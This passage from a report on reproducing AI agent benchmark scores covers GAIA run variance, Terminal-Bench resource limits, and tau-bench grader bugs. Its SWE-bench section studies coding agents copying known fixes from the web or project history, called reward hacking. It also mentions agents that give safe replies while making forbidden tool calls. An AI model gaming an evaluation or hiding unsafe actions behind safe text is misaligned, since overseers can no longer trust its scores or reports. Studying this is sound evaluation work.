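| 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 0.561 | 3.8 |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3 | 0.774 | 3.2 |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2 | 0.662 | 2.7 |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2 | 0.745 | 2.7 |
| 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2 | 0.629 | 6.0 |

For someone checking a rerun, $\sigma_w^2$, the variance between runs on the same question, is more useful than the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that single runs of GPT-4o on Level 3 are essentially unreliable, because about 70% of the variance comes from inconsistency between runs. But GPT-5's ICC on Level 3 is twice as high, and its score varies more from run to run. GPT-4o's ICC is low because it fails nearly every Level 3 question, so the questions hardly differ from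 one another, even though its score stays near zero.

The ICC estimate also depends on the number of attempts per question. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it fell from 0.428 after two attempts to 0.304 after 64. With only a few attempts, luck makes some questions look easier or harder than they are, so the agent appears more consistent. The estimates settled after about 8 to 16 attempts on Levels 1 and 2, and about 32 on Level 3. A team that repeats its evaluation two or three times will therefore tend to overestimate the ICC.

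For a single run of all 165 questions, the figures imply a standard deviation of about 2.0 points with either model. Two single runs should differ by no more than about 5.5 points in 95% of cases, roughly half the limit from the first check. Mustahsan and colleagues also ran o4-mini deep research, a more agent-like system, eight times per question. It scored 40.0% with an ICC of 0.621, so the same 95% limit for two of its runs is about 6.5 points.

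Tests by Bjarnason and colleagues suggest similar values. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points on 500 coding tasks. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so the same inconsistency on 165 tasks would produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 to 3.1 points.

### What chance can explain in these reruns

By the stricter standard, the 9-task drop for Open Deep Research (5.5 points) is about the largest that chance could produce, so it only weakly supports the claim in *OAgents* that current frameworks reproduce poorly. The three large drops are far beyond that limit.

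The 5.5-point range is probably too narrow for a rerun by another team. Mustahsan and colleagues repeated one setup on one set of services, while a second team works on different machines, often months later. The agents Mustahsan and colleagues tested also had web search but apparently no tools for GAIA's attached files. An agent that can't open a recording fails that question every time, which makes its results look consistent, so a framework with more tools may vary more.

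Published scores also tend to benefit from luck. If a team runs its framework three times and publishes the best score, that score will on average be about 1.7 points above the framework's true mean, assuming a standard deviation of 2.0 points. A single rerun would then score lower on average even if nothing had changed. Random variation is a weaker explanation when all five reruns score lower, but publishing the best run could have contributed to each drop.

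Averaging several runs reduces the noise. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, ran each of the 103 text-only validation questions eight times. Their small model averaged 41.6% after training on example runs and 42.8% after further reinforcement learning. If their agent's scores vary about as much between runs as the GPT-5 agent's, two eight-run averages could differ by up to 2.5 points by chance, so the 1.2-point gain from reinforcement learning could be due to chance too.

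When a second team averages more of its own runs, it reduces the random error in its own result but not in the published score. If the published score comes from one run, and scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs, it may be up to 3.9 points from the framework's true average. Only the original team can narrow that range, by publishing several runs with the result for each task.

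## Machine resources, network access and task revisions on coding benchmarks

A rerun on a different machine can produce a different score from the published one, even with the original model, framework and library versions. This happened to Anthropic with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents, such as compiling software or repairing a Git repository. Each task has its own container, tests that grade the agent's work, and recommended amounts of processing power and memory. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster.

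### One memory limit, enforced in two ways

According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the mismatch came from how each setup enforced the recommended values. Container software accepts two numbers for memory, the amount it reserves and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended value, so for a task that specified 4 GB, for example, the software would reserve 4 GB and end the run if it used more, even briefly. The official leaderboard ran on another company's service, which allowed short overruns.

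Anthropic then tested six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, framework and tasks. It reported error rates for three of the settings.

| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors (%) | Score compared with strict limit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount (strict) | 5.8 | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1 | about +2 (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5 | +6 (p < 0.01) |

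Increasing machine resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The score rose less than the error rate fell, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Increasing resources further reduced errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost 4. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, more than 2 points of that gain must have come from runs that would not have crashed under the lower limit.

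In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing pandas, scikit-learn and other large libraries, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. The memory limit therefore affects which of these models looks better at the task.

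Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both numbers for each task, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. A limit of three times the recommended amount meets this standard on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But the standard is easier to meet with fewer runs, since a small experiment can miss a real difference. A p-value of 0.40 does not show that the 2-point rise was due to chance, and 2 points can separate adjacent leaderboard entries. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

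The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic gave agents up to five times the baseline memory on 227 problems, with ten runs each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model service responded more slowly when it was busy, but did not measure this.

### Terminal-Bench from 2.0 to 4.0

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench released version 2.1 in May 2026, with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. The release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026) list nine tasks that depended on something outside the container that had since changed, although the benchmark had pinned its container images. Eight tasks allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution, and others had instructions that did not match their tests. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 12 tasks with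 changed external dependencies, 8 with too few resources and 16 with mismatched instructions and tests, with some tasks in more than one group.

Buchanan led the revision, and she and her colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The agents' ranking stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.958), but individual scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved by three places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most. Judging by the pass rates for the 28 tasks, the average score on the whole benchmark rose by about 4.2 points, and five tasks account for 3.4 of those points. On one of the five, polyglot-c-py, the share of successful runs rose from 5% to 80% after a change to the tests alone.

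Version 3.0, released in July, has 74 new and harder tasks. Shaw (2026) labelled it an alpha release on its dataset page, *terminal-bench/terminal-bench-3*, and warned that tasks would continue to change. For version 4.0, released in August, the maintainers removed eight tasks, leaving 66. Of the eight removed, two were always solved by current models, two triggered refusals, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Terminal-Bench reports fixes to 19 other tasks, while *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard page from Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, lists 20.

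The maintainers also reset the time, processor and memory limits using Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more time and computing resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that would not affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours. Justin Bauer, a reviewer for the benchmark, explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that agents had been failing some tasks only because the limits were too low.

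This is a bigger change than the one in version 2.1, where the maintainers kept limits close to what each task's author had intended, but at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and tests needed. Speed still mattered a great deal in version 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs had run out of time, excluding runs with other infrastructure failures (about 27% of the total). When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of a 20-point gap between two frameworks running GPT-5.4 disappeared. Version 4.0 allows eight hours per task, so it mostly tests whether an agent can do the work at all.

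The table shows six models' scores on three of the versions. The 2.1 and 3.0 scores come from the Terminal-Bench announcement of version 3.0, and the 4.0 scores from Snorkel AI.

| Model | 2.1 (%) | 3.0 (%) | 4.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8 | 33.8 | 44.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
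| Sonnet 5 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 12.4 |

Treating these scores as one series would wrongly suggest that Fable 5 lost 50 points and then regained 11. Comparing different models across versions can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5 on both version 2.1 and version 4.0, but its 58.2% on version 4.0 looks much worse than Fable 5's 83.8% on version 2.1. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports 87.4% for Astra on version 2.1.

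Removing tasks explains little of Fable 5's rise between 3.0 and 4.0. Its 33.8% on 3.0 is about 25 of 74 tasks. If those 25 included the two tasks that the maintainers removed for being too easy and none of the other six removed tasks, its score without all eight would have been 23 of 66, or about 35%. The other 10 points must come from the revised tasks, the new limits, other differences between the runs, or chance. The leaderboard gives a margin of 3.8 points for Fable 5.

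By the same calculation, Sonnet 5 would have scored at most 13.3% without those eight tasks, so removing them could explain most of its fall to 12.4%. Sonnet 5 still ran into limits on version 4.0, including a cap on output length that the maintainers could have raised. Grok 4.5 ran in Cursor's command-line agent on version 3.0 and in Grok Build on version 4.0, so the change of framework could explain part of its 5.4-point fall.

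### Network access as an unlisted tool

Some benchmarks leave the network open, which can matter more than memory. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual take their tasks from changes that open-source developers have already made, so the answers are usually online. An agent that can run shell commands can download them even if its framework has no web search tool. Some containers also include the project's later history, where the agent can find the fix offline. Network access and this history are in effect extra tools that only some systems may have, and a framework's published tool list may not mention them.

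In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, which sells a coding agent, reran both benchmarks with these routes closed. Cursor replaced each project's history with a single starting commit and restored the original history only for grading. It also blocked network access except to an approved list of sites that host software packages. The table gives some of the SWE-bench Multilingual results, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets.

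| Model | Standard (%) | Restricted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress depended on access to the network or the project history. On SWE-bench Pro, the drops were larger for Opus 4.8 (87.1% to 73.0%) and Composer 2.5 (74.7% to 54.0%), while Opus 4.6 again changed by less than a point.

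The difference may not be due entirely to copied answers, because the restrictions also remove legitimate help, such as documentation and discussions of similar bugs. Opus 4.6 scored almost the same without this help, which suggests that it matters little, but newer models might make better use of it. Cursor therefore had an AI model read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the fix or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it searched the project history for the fix.

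The size of the difference also depends on Cursor's setup. Its containers predated a SWE-bench update that removed later repository history, so a team using newer containers would have had one fewer shortcut to block. Agents also looked for the answer more often when Cursor's prompts told them to keep working without stopping.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. Its own model, Composer 2.5, competes with the others in the table. The company also runs CursorBench, a benchmark built from private code, which Jain recommends as a way to avoid the problem. But the restrictions hurt Composer, which fell from ninth to last among the 18 configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual and had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro.

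*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that none of eight models scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual when the test removed only the later project history, and that Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points. Opus 4.7 lost less in all of Cursor's tests on the same benchmark, even though those tests also restricted the network, so the effect seems to vary with the framework and the containers. On *GameLogicBench* (2026), whose tasks are built from public game code, all four configurations compared did better with an open network.

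Earlier models may not have used these routes much. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) gave agents web access on SWE-bench, checked the runs by hand and found no copied answers. Less than 1% of the tool calls accessed the web. One of the models was Sonnet 4.5, which is older than all the Claude models Cursor tested. A benchmark with an open network can therefore be fairly safe from copied answers for one generation of models but not for the next.

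Coding benchmarks have no common rule on whether agents can use the internet or see a project's history. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark on finding and fixing bugs, allows neither. Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows internet access but tells agents not to look for solutions. Terminal-Bench calls this instruction "surprisingly effective", although two tasks were later removed because their solutions were public. On SWE-bench Pro, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety hides the project history but blocks only five GitHub addresses, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

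Differences in setup make a reproduced baseline hard to interpret. CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex framework and got 54.7%, while OpenAI reported 57.7%. The sites CAIS blocked might explain the 3-point gap, but so might the machine (8 processors and 16 GB of memory per task), the 100-minute limit, or chance. With Opus 4.6, CAIS scored 3.3 points above Anthropic's reported score, using a different framework. CAIS publishes its limits and restrictions, so another team could test the effect of each one separately.

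### Repairs, new conditions and closed shortcuts

Some changes to these benchmarks repair a task that rejected correct work, so earlier scores were too low. Others close a shortcut, so earlier scores may have been too high. Changes such as the eight-hour limit alter what the benchmark tests. In those cases, the earlier scores were accurate, but they measured something different.

Under Terminal-Bench's current numbering rule, a change in a version's first number means that teams have to run their agents again, a change in the second means that they can regrade saved outputs, and a change in the third means that old scores still stand. Version 2.1 came before this rule, and its changes to the instructions and resource limits in 2.0 would now require a new first number. The current Terminal-Bench instructions use version 4.1.0, so teams with saved 4.0 outputs should only need to regrade them.

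Repairing a task can also change its difficulty. Before version 2.1 came out, the AI company Z.ai released its own corrected copy of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to match the tests. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues point out that stating what the tests require gives the agent part of the answer. Both repairs stop agents from failing when they follow the instructions, but Z.ai's may also make the task easier.

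Repairs can also lower scores. The success rate fell on 10 of the 28 tasks revised in version 2.1. It fell most on overfull-hbox, from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the old tests had accepted some wrong answers. A broken container had left those tests with nothing to compare answers against. Other tasks changed in several ways at once, so it is impossible to say which change made the difference. On caffe-cifar-10, for example, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 69.2% after the maintainers changed the instructions, container, tests, time limit, memory and processors.

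Scores can be corrected for shortcuts without a rerun by counting every run that used one as a failure, but this can also penalize legitimate runs. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a rule like this. If a framework cannot block certain commands for reading project history, a successful run that contains one of them counts as failed, even if the agent used the command only to find out why a line of code was written.

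Counting runs that retrieved the fix as failures can greatly underestimate how a model would score without shortcuts. In Cursor's test of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, 63% of successful runs had retrieved the fix. This correction would reduce the score from 87.1% to about 32%, but the model scored 73.0% when Cursor blocked the shortcuts and ran it again. In most of the tasks where it had looked up the answer, it could apparently also find a solution on its own, or perhaps remember one from its training data.

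The restricted score may itself be too low. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. One common fault was a test that required details missing from the instructions. An agent that copies the original fix gets those details right, but an agent that writes its own valid solution can fail. Part of the 14.1-point drop for Opus 4.8 when copying was blocked may therefore reflect faults in the benchmark.

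## The same runs scored differently

A reproduced baseline can differ from the reported score even if the agent behaves identically in both evaluations, because the two teams may score the runs differently. One grader may have a bug, or both may work as intended but apply different rules. The bug in the first case below raised a success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%.

### A grader that left the answer in the database

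tau-bench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records in a database. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the state that the reference solution would produce. Some tasks also require certain text in its replies.

The grader works out the correct state by carrying out the reference solution on the agent's own database, and it never restores the agent's version. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced how this can produce wrong scores. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an order, and the agent says goodbye without doing anything:

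1. The session ends with the order still open. The grader calculates a hash of the database.
2. The grader resets the database, cancels the order as the reference solution requires, and calculates another hash.
3. The hashes differ, so the grader correctly returns a failing score. The database still contains the cancelled order.
4. After the session, a separate evaluation harness asks for the score again. The grader hashes the database, which now holds the reference solution.
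5. The grader repeats the reference solution, gets a matching hash, and passes the run.

tau-bench's own runner uses the score from step 3, which this bug does not affect. Chen's harness used the score from step 5. A published tau-bench score is at risk only if a team read the score a second time in this way, and Chen does not identify any that did.

Chen had tested four agents on 30 of the shop tasks, with six models playing the customer, two languages and three repetitions, or 4,320 runs in total. The model provider offered no fixed model versions, so Chen could not reproduce the runs. Instead, Chen replayed each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the final state with the correct one.

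The replay seems reliable. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character. The bug does not affect runs in which the agent reached the step limit, and the replay gave all 137 of these the same database result as before. Chen points out that matching tool results support the replay but do not prove that every hidden part of the database matched.

After the correction, the number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall, 1,244 runs changed from success to failure and none changed in the other direction.

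The faulty check also appears to have stopped measuring the agents' work. With the bug, all 4,183 runs that ended normally should pass. Eleven passes among the runs that reached the step limit would bring the total to exactly 4,194. The uncorrected success rate therefore depended almost entirely on whether the agent finished in time and included the required text.

| Agent | Uncorrected (%) | Corrected (%) | Change (points) |
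|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0 | 64.4 | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7 | 73.1 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9 | 71.9 | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6 | 52.5 | −33.1 |
| All four | 94.3 | 65.5 | −28.8 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from first place to third after the correction, but its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. In the corrected scores, Qwen3.7-Plus led DeepSeek by 8.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 15.6. The bug had hidden a probable difference between DeepSeek and the two best Qwen models. The corrected scores do not establish a single winner, because Qwen3.7-Plus led Qwen3.8-Max by only 1.2 points, which could also be due to chance.

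The number of points lost differed between agents and even more between tasks, so subtracting 29 points from each uncorrected score would not have given the right results. The median task lost 19.1 points, while nine of the 30 lost more than 40.

The corrected scores may still be too high, because Chen kept tau-bench's original text check. That check accepts a required number even when it appears inside a longer one, so an agent that should say "10" can pass by saying "100".

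A simple way to test for the database bug is to take a task that requires a change to the database, have the agent do nothing, and score the run twice. The run should fail both times. The test needs a failed run because a run that the agent solved can pass both times and leave the database looking the same. To catch the bug in solved runs, Chen also compares the recorded list of the agent's actions, because scoring changes that list.

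### Changing only the scoring rule

Scores can also change without a bug. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) rescored public archives of model outputs and agent runs. It kept the outputs fixed and changed only what it calls the reporting rule, which covers grading and the choice of which runs to count.

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Scoring code | 0.6 |
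| GPQA (science questions) | How the code finds the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether missing patches count as failures | 2.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rule or language-model judge | 4.2 |
| tau-bench | Final database or list of tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Definition of a pass | 20.9 |

On MLE-Bench, 34.2% of the saved entries beat the median human competitor, but only 13.3% reached the gold-medal standard. This gap is expected because the two standards differ, but it becomes a problem when one paper uses "pass rate" for the first figure and another uses it for the second.

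The tau-bench result is more worrying, because both scoring rules are supposed to measure whether the agent completed the task. Changing the rule reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A grader that compares tool calls can fail an agent that reaches the correct result through different calls, while a grader that checks only the final database would pass it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the difference comes from how missing patches are scored. Masters and colleagues compared two coding frameworks, SWE-agent and Agentless, both running GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 issues, and Agentless for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if they are excluded. Excluding them raises a framework's score when it submits no patch for issues it would probably have failed.

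A language-model judge introduces errors of its own. The four graders disagreed on 274 of 5,064 saved BrowseComp answers. In 26 of those cases, a judge apparently rejected an answer that matched the reference exactly.

Masters and colleagues conclude that scoring rules matter more as tasks become more complex. The table fits this, but the rules they changed are not comparable, and a stricter pass mark would lower the score on a simple benchmark too. They also needed archives that at least two existing rules could score, so the table shows how large these effects can be but not their typical size.

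Rescoring can also measure something that the original evaluation did not. GAP is a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. In 4,855 of its saved runs, the agent's written reply was safe, but in 1,002 of these (20.6%) the agent had also made a forbidden tool call. Scoring only the replies would count all 4,855 runs as safe.

### Failed runs that the score leaves out

Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 repositories that compute benchmark or training scores to see how each handles crashed runs. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. Eleven absorbed serious failures into the score without notice, 31 dropped failures without a visible count, and 9 logged them somewhere else. These add up to 51 because one repository handles failures differently in two of its tests.

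SWE-agent can delete a crashed task from the file it submits for grading, so the task is never graded. AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, calculates accuracy only over runs that had no error. Suppose an agent solves 90 of GAIA's 165 validation questions, gets 60 wrong and crashes on 15. Its score is 54.5% if the crashes count as failures and 60.0% if the software drops them. The reader sees only one of these scores and can't tell whether the 15 crashed runs were dropped.

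The audit describes what the software reports by default, but a paper can report more. Starace's GAIA study, for instance, counted each type of unfinished run. It used Inspect, which Masters and colleagues rate among the better repositories because it reports errors in individual runs unless the user turns this off. Masters and colleagues chose the 50 repositories to cover several kinds of software, so their result is not an estimate for all agent research.

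The same paper lists 37 cases where different conventions affect success rates, costs or timings. This list is weaker evidence about success rates than the rescoring tests, because the paper labels only five cases as the same output measured in two ways. Four of those concern tokens or costs, and the fifth compares SWE-agent with Agentless, two systems that wrote different patches.

### Five graders for the same answers

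Huang and colleagues, who built MASLab, tested how much the choice of grader affects scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They ran every method on the same Llama model, scored the answers with five graders, and had people check the grading.

| Grader | Agreement with human checks (%) |
|---|---|
| General language model, in two steps | 98.59 |
| xVerify, a smaller model trained to check answers | 98.35 |
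| Rule from DyLAN, a multi-agent method | 65.65 |
| Rule labelled "HF" | 41.65 |
| Rule in the style of the original MATH code | 27.29 |

The two-step grader uses a language model to extract the final answer and then compare it with the reference. AgentVerse, a method that recruits a team of agents for each problem, scored 79.0% with this grader and 25.6% with the rule in the style of the original MATH code. MAV, which uses several models to check candidate answers, ranked first with the two-step grader but tenth with DyLAN's rule. DyLAN rose from fifth to third under its own rule.

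Rules like these usually look for the answer in a particular format, so a correct answer in another format can fail. AgentVerse's 25.6% probably reflects its answer formatting more than its mathematical ability. Small grading errors can also change the ranking a lot because the methods have such similar scores. In the main MATH results, 11 of the 12 methods scored between 72.8% and 79.8%.

The test may somewhat understate how well the rules work. Huang and colleagues changed how DyLAN returns its final answer so that all the graders could read it, and a rule may work better on the output it was designed for. GAIA, for example, specifies the exact answer format, which makes a simple rule much safer. The two-step grader also used the same Llama model that had produced the answers. The human checks suggest that this did little harm on MATH, but they don't show whether this also holds for GAIA,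 where MASLab also uses a language-model grader by default.

### Separating a scoring difference from a tool difference

If the original team has published its runs, another team can score them with its own grader before looking for a fault in the tools. Let $R_0$ be the original runs and $R_1$ the reruns, and let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the graders the two teams used. If $S(R, g)$ is the score that grader $g$ gives to runs $R$, the gap between the published score and the rerun is

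$$S(R_0,g_0)-S(R_1,g_1)=\underbrace{S(R_0,g_0)-S(R_0,g_1)}_{\text{scoring}}+\underbrace{S(R_0,g_1)-S(R_1,g_1)}_{\text{behaviour}}$$

The scoring part compares two scores for identical runs, so tools cannot affect it. The behaviour part includes the effects of the tools, the model, the outside services and chance.

Suppose a framework's reported score on GAIA is 99 out of 165 and another team's rerun scores 86. The second team applies its own grader to the original runs and gets 91. The difference in grading therefore accounts for 8 of the 13 lost tasks, and the agent's behaviour for the other 5. The team can then compare the logs for the tasks whose results changed. If the original agent received a transcript of a recording and the rerun agent received an error, the audio tool is the likely cause.

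It also helps to reverse the calculation by applying the original grader to the reruns. If that gives 93, scoring accounts for 7 tasks and behaviour for 6. The split can change because a grader may be stricter about the kinds of answers that one set of runs contains. If the two calculations differ widely, the team should report both.

According to a note on the leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, a benchmark on reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a framework based on Claude Code than with the leaderboard's own framework, especially after someone corrected a few grading errors by hand. The improvement therefore reflects both the new framework and the corrected scoring. Applying the same corrections to the old framework's runs would separate the two effects, and the leaderboard offers its run records for download.

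Saved results for each task also help when a benchmark turns out to have faulty tasks. Princeton warns on its page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies, and recommends a version with only the other 26. A team that kept its results by task can calculate its score on those 26 without rerunning anything.

### When saved runs cannot settle the question

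A run can be rescored only if the saved data includes what the grader needs, which varies between benchmarks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) contrasts OSWorld, which checks the state of the system after the run, with MedAgentBench, which judges a change to a record by the request the agent sent. The saved request may be enough to rescore a MedAgentBench run, but rescoring an OSWorld run would require a copy of the final state or a reliable way to recreate it.

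Replaying tool calls does not always recreate that state. tau-bench's successor, tau2-bench, avoids the database bug by replaying each run in a fresh environment. But users have reported that some tools return results that depend on the time, and that others may change the database before returning an error. Depending on how the replay handles such an error, the replay can fail or the agent can receive credit for a state it never produced. Chen also tried to extend the grader tests to another benchmark, AppWorld, but could not reconstruct the correct final state from its recorded calls.

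A saved record can also be wrong. When tau-bench's grader runs the reference solution, it adds the solution's tool calls to the environment's list of the agent's actions. A user report that Chen cites found such additions in 1,523 of 2,334 airline records (65.3%) in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's public archive. In 58 records, the full reference solution appeared even though the agent had called no tools. Anyone who replayed that list could credit an agent with calls it never made. Chen avoided this by using a separate log of each agent's calls.

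Some records contain too little evidence to decide whether a run was scored correctly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed records of 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and included a category for insufficient evidence, alongside agent failures, grader errors and broken tasks. The review covered only failures, so it could not find runs that had wrongly passed, like the 1,244 in Chen's data.

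Chen describes an audit in which Gao and Zhou handle uncertain records by reporting a range. If the evidence supports a pass in $P$ of $N$ runs and leaves $U$ undecided, the score lies between

$$\frac{P}{N} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P+U}{N}$$

With 90 supported passes and 10 undecided runs on GAIA, the score could be anywhere from 54.5% to 60.6%. A reported score of 60.0% would fit that range, but so would 55%, so the records could not establish whether a rerun at 55% had done worse.

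Rescoring saved answers also doesn't show how the agent would have behaved under another grader. AFlow, for example, uses a grader to choose between candidate workflows, so it might have chosen a different workflow with a stricter grader. Similarly, AgentVerse might have scored far above 25.6% if its prompt had asked for the format that the rule expected.

If a tool fault ended a run early, there is nothing after that point to score, so the team can learn what the agent would have done next only by running it again with a working tool. If a transcription tool returned empty text, as MarkItDown can, the team would have to check the original audio file to find out whether anyone was speaking.

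## How to report a reproduced baseline

When two published scores for the same system disagree, readers often can't find out why. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model, one from a paper and one from a blog post, that were about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still did not know which score to cite. The two teams had used different frameworks, and the official framework's version label no longer pointed to the same code.

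They then scored 12 benchmark papers on how fully each describes five things: the benchmark and its grader, the agent framework, the model settings, the cost, and the failures. Full disclosure of an item earns 1, partial disclosure 0.5 and none 0. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of its runs or the digest of a container image. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the zeros are debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its framework because it tested models without one.

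A paper that reports a score for another team's system should also explain where that score came from. Three recent papers handled this, or the correction of an earlier score, in very different ways.

### Copied scores

*JoyAgent-JDGenie* compares its own framework, which scored 75.2% on GAIA validation, with 16 other systems. It took the scores for two of them, Open Deep Research (55.2%) and Smolagents (49.7%), from the OAgents paper because replicating them would have needed too much computing. It names the source, so readers can trace both numbers. The two scores appear to belong to the same system, the first as originally reported and the second as rerun by the OAgents team. If so, the JoyAgent table presents a nine-task reproduction gap as a difference between two competing frameworks.

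Other rows in the table mix conditions without a label. Search-o1-32B's score of 39.8% cannot come from a whole number of correct answers out of 165, but it matches 41 of the 103 text-only questions. Its scores by level also fit that smaller set. The same is true of the other three models in its group. The OAgents row gives a pass@1 overall score of 66.7%, but its scores by level add up to 122 correct answers, which is its pass@3 result of 73.9%. OAgents therefore seems to beat JoyAgent on Level 3 by 53.9% to 42.3%, but this compares the best of three attempts with a single attempt.

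Even a correctly copied score omits the conditions of the original run. JoyAgent scored 75.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet and Google search, 58.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet and Bing, and 55.8% with GPT-4.1. Changing the model or the search engine shifted its score by nearly as much as its 20-point lead over Open Deep Research, which used OpenAI's o1. The lead is therefore weak evidence that JoyAgent has the better design.

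Copying scores is still reasonable when a rerun is too expensive. The table should then give the source, question set, number of attempts and model for each copied score.

### Averaged scores

Wang and colleagues compared their AgentSPEX framework with Live-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. For Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5, they averaged the published score with "a locally reproduced score of 78.0%". Their table also shows 78.0% for this baseline, but they do not give the published score.

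If the rerun and the average were both 78.0%, the published score must also have been 78.0%. But the note could mean that only the average was 78.0%. The two scores might then have been 79.0% and 77.0%, or 80.0% and 76.0%, and a reader can't tell which.

The 6.8-point drop that Wang and colleagues report for Live-SWE-agent after the switch to Opus 4.6 depends on which Opus 4.5 score is used as the baseline. To measure the drop, they should compare their own runs on the two models. If their rerun on Opus 4.5 had scored 76.0%, the drop would be 4.8 points.

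Averaging a reported score with a rerun assumes that both runs used the same setup, which is what the rerun is meant to test. If the setups do match, the mean is less noisy than either score alone. For the hypothetical framework with a reported score of 60.0% and a rerun of 55.2%, the average is 57.6%. Neither team obtained that score, and reporting only the average would hide the 4.8-point gap that needs explaining.

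The main results table in the AgentSPEX paper also reports averages, in this case over the two Claude models. AgentSPEX averages 77.1% and Live-SWE-agent 74.6%, but the appendix, which lists each model separately, shows that Live-SWE-agent scored higher with Opus 4.5.

### A corrected score

The company behind the agent Leni first reported 77.6% on GAIA validation. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* replaces this with 75.2%, because the earlier figure combined attempts chosen in different ways. The earlier Level 3 count in the table is calculated from the other published counts.

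| Level | Earlier count | Corrected count | Problem with the earlier count |
|---|---|---|---|
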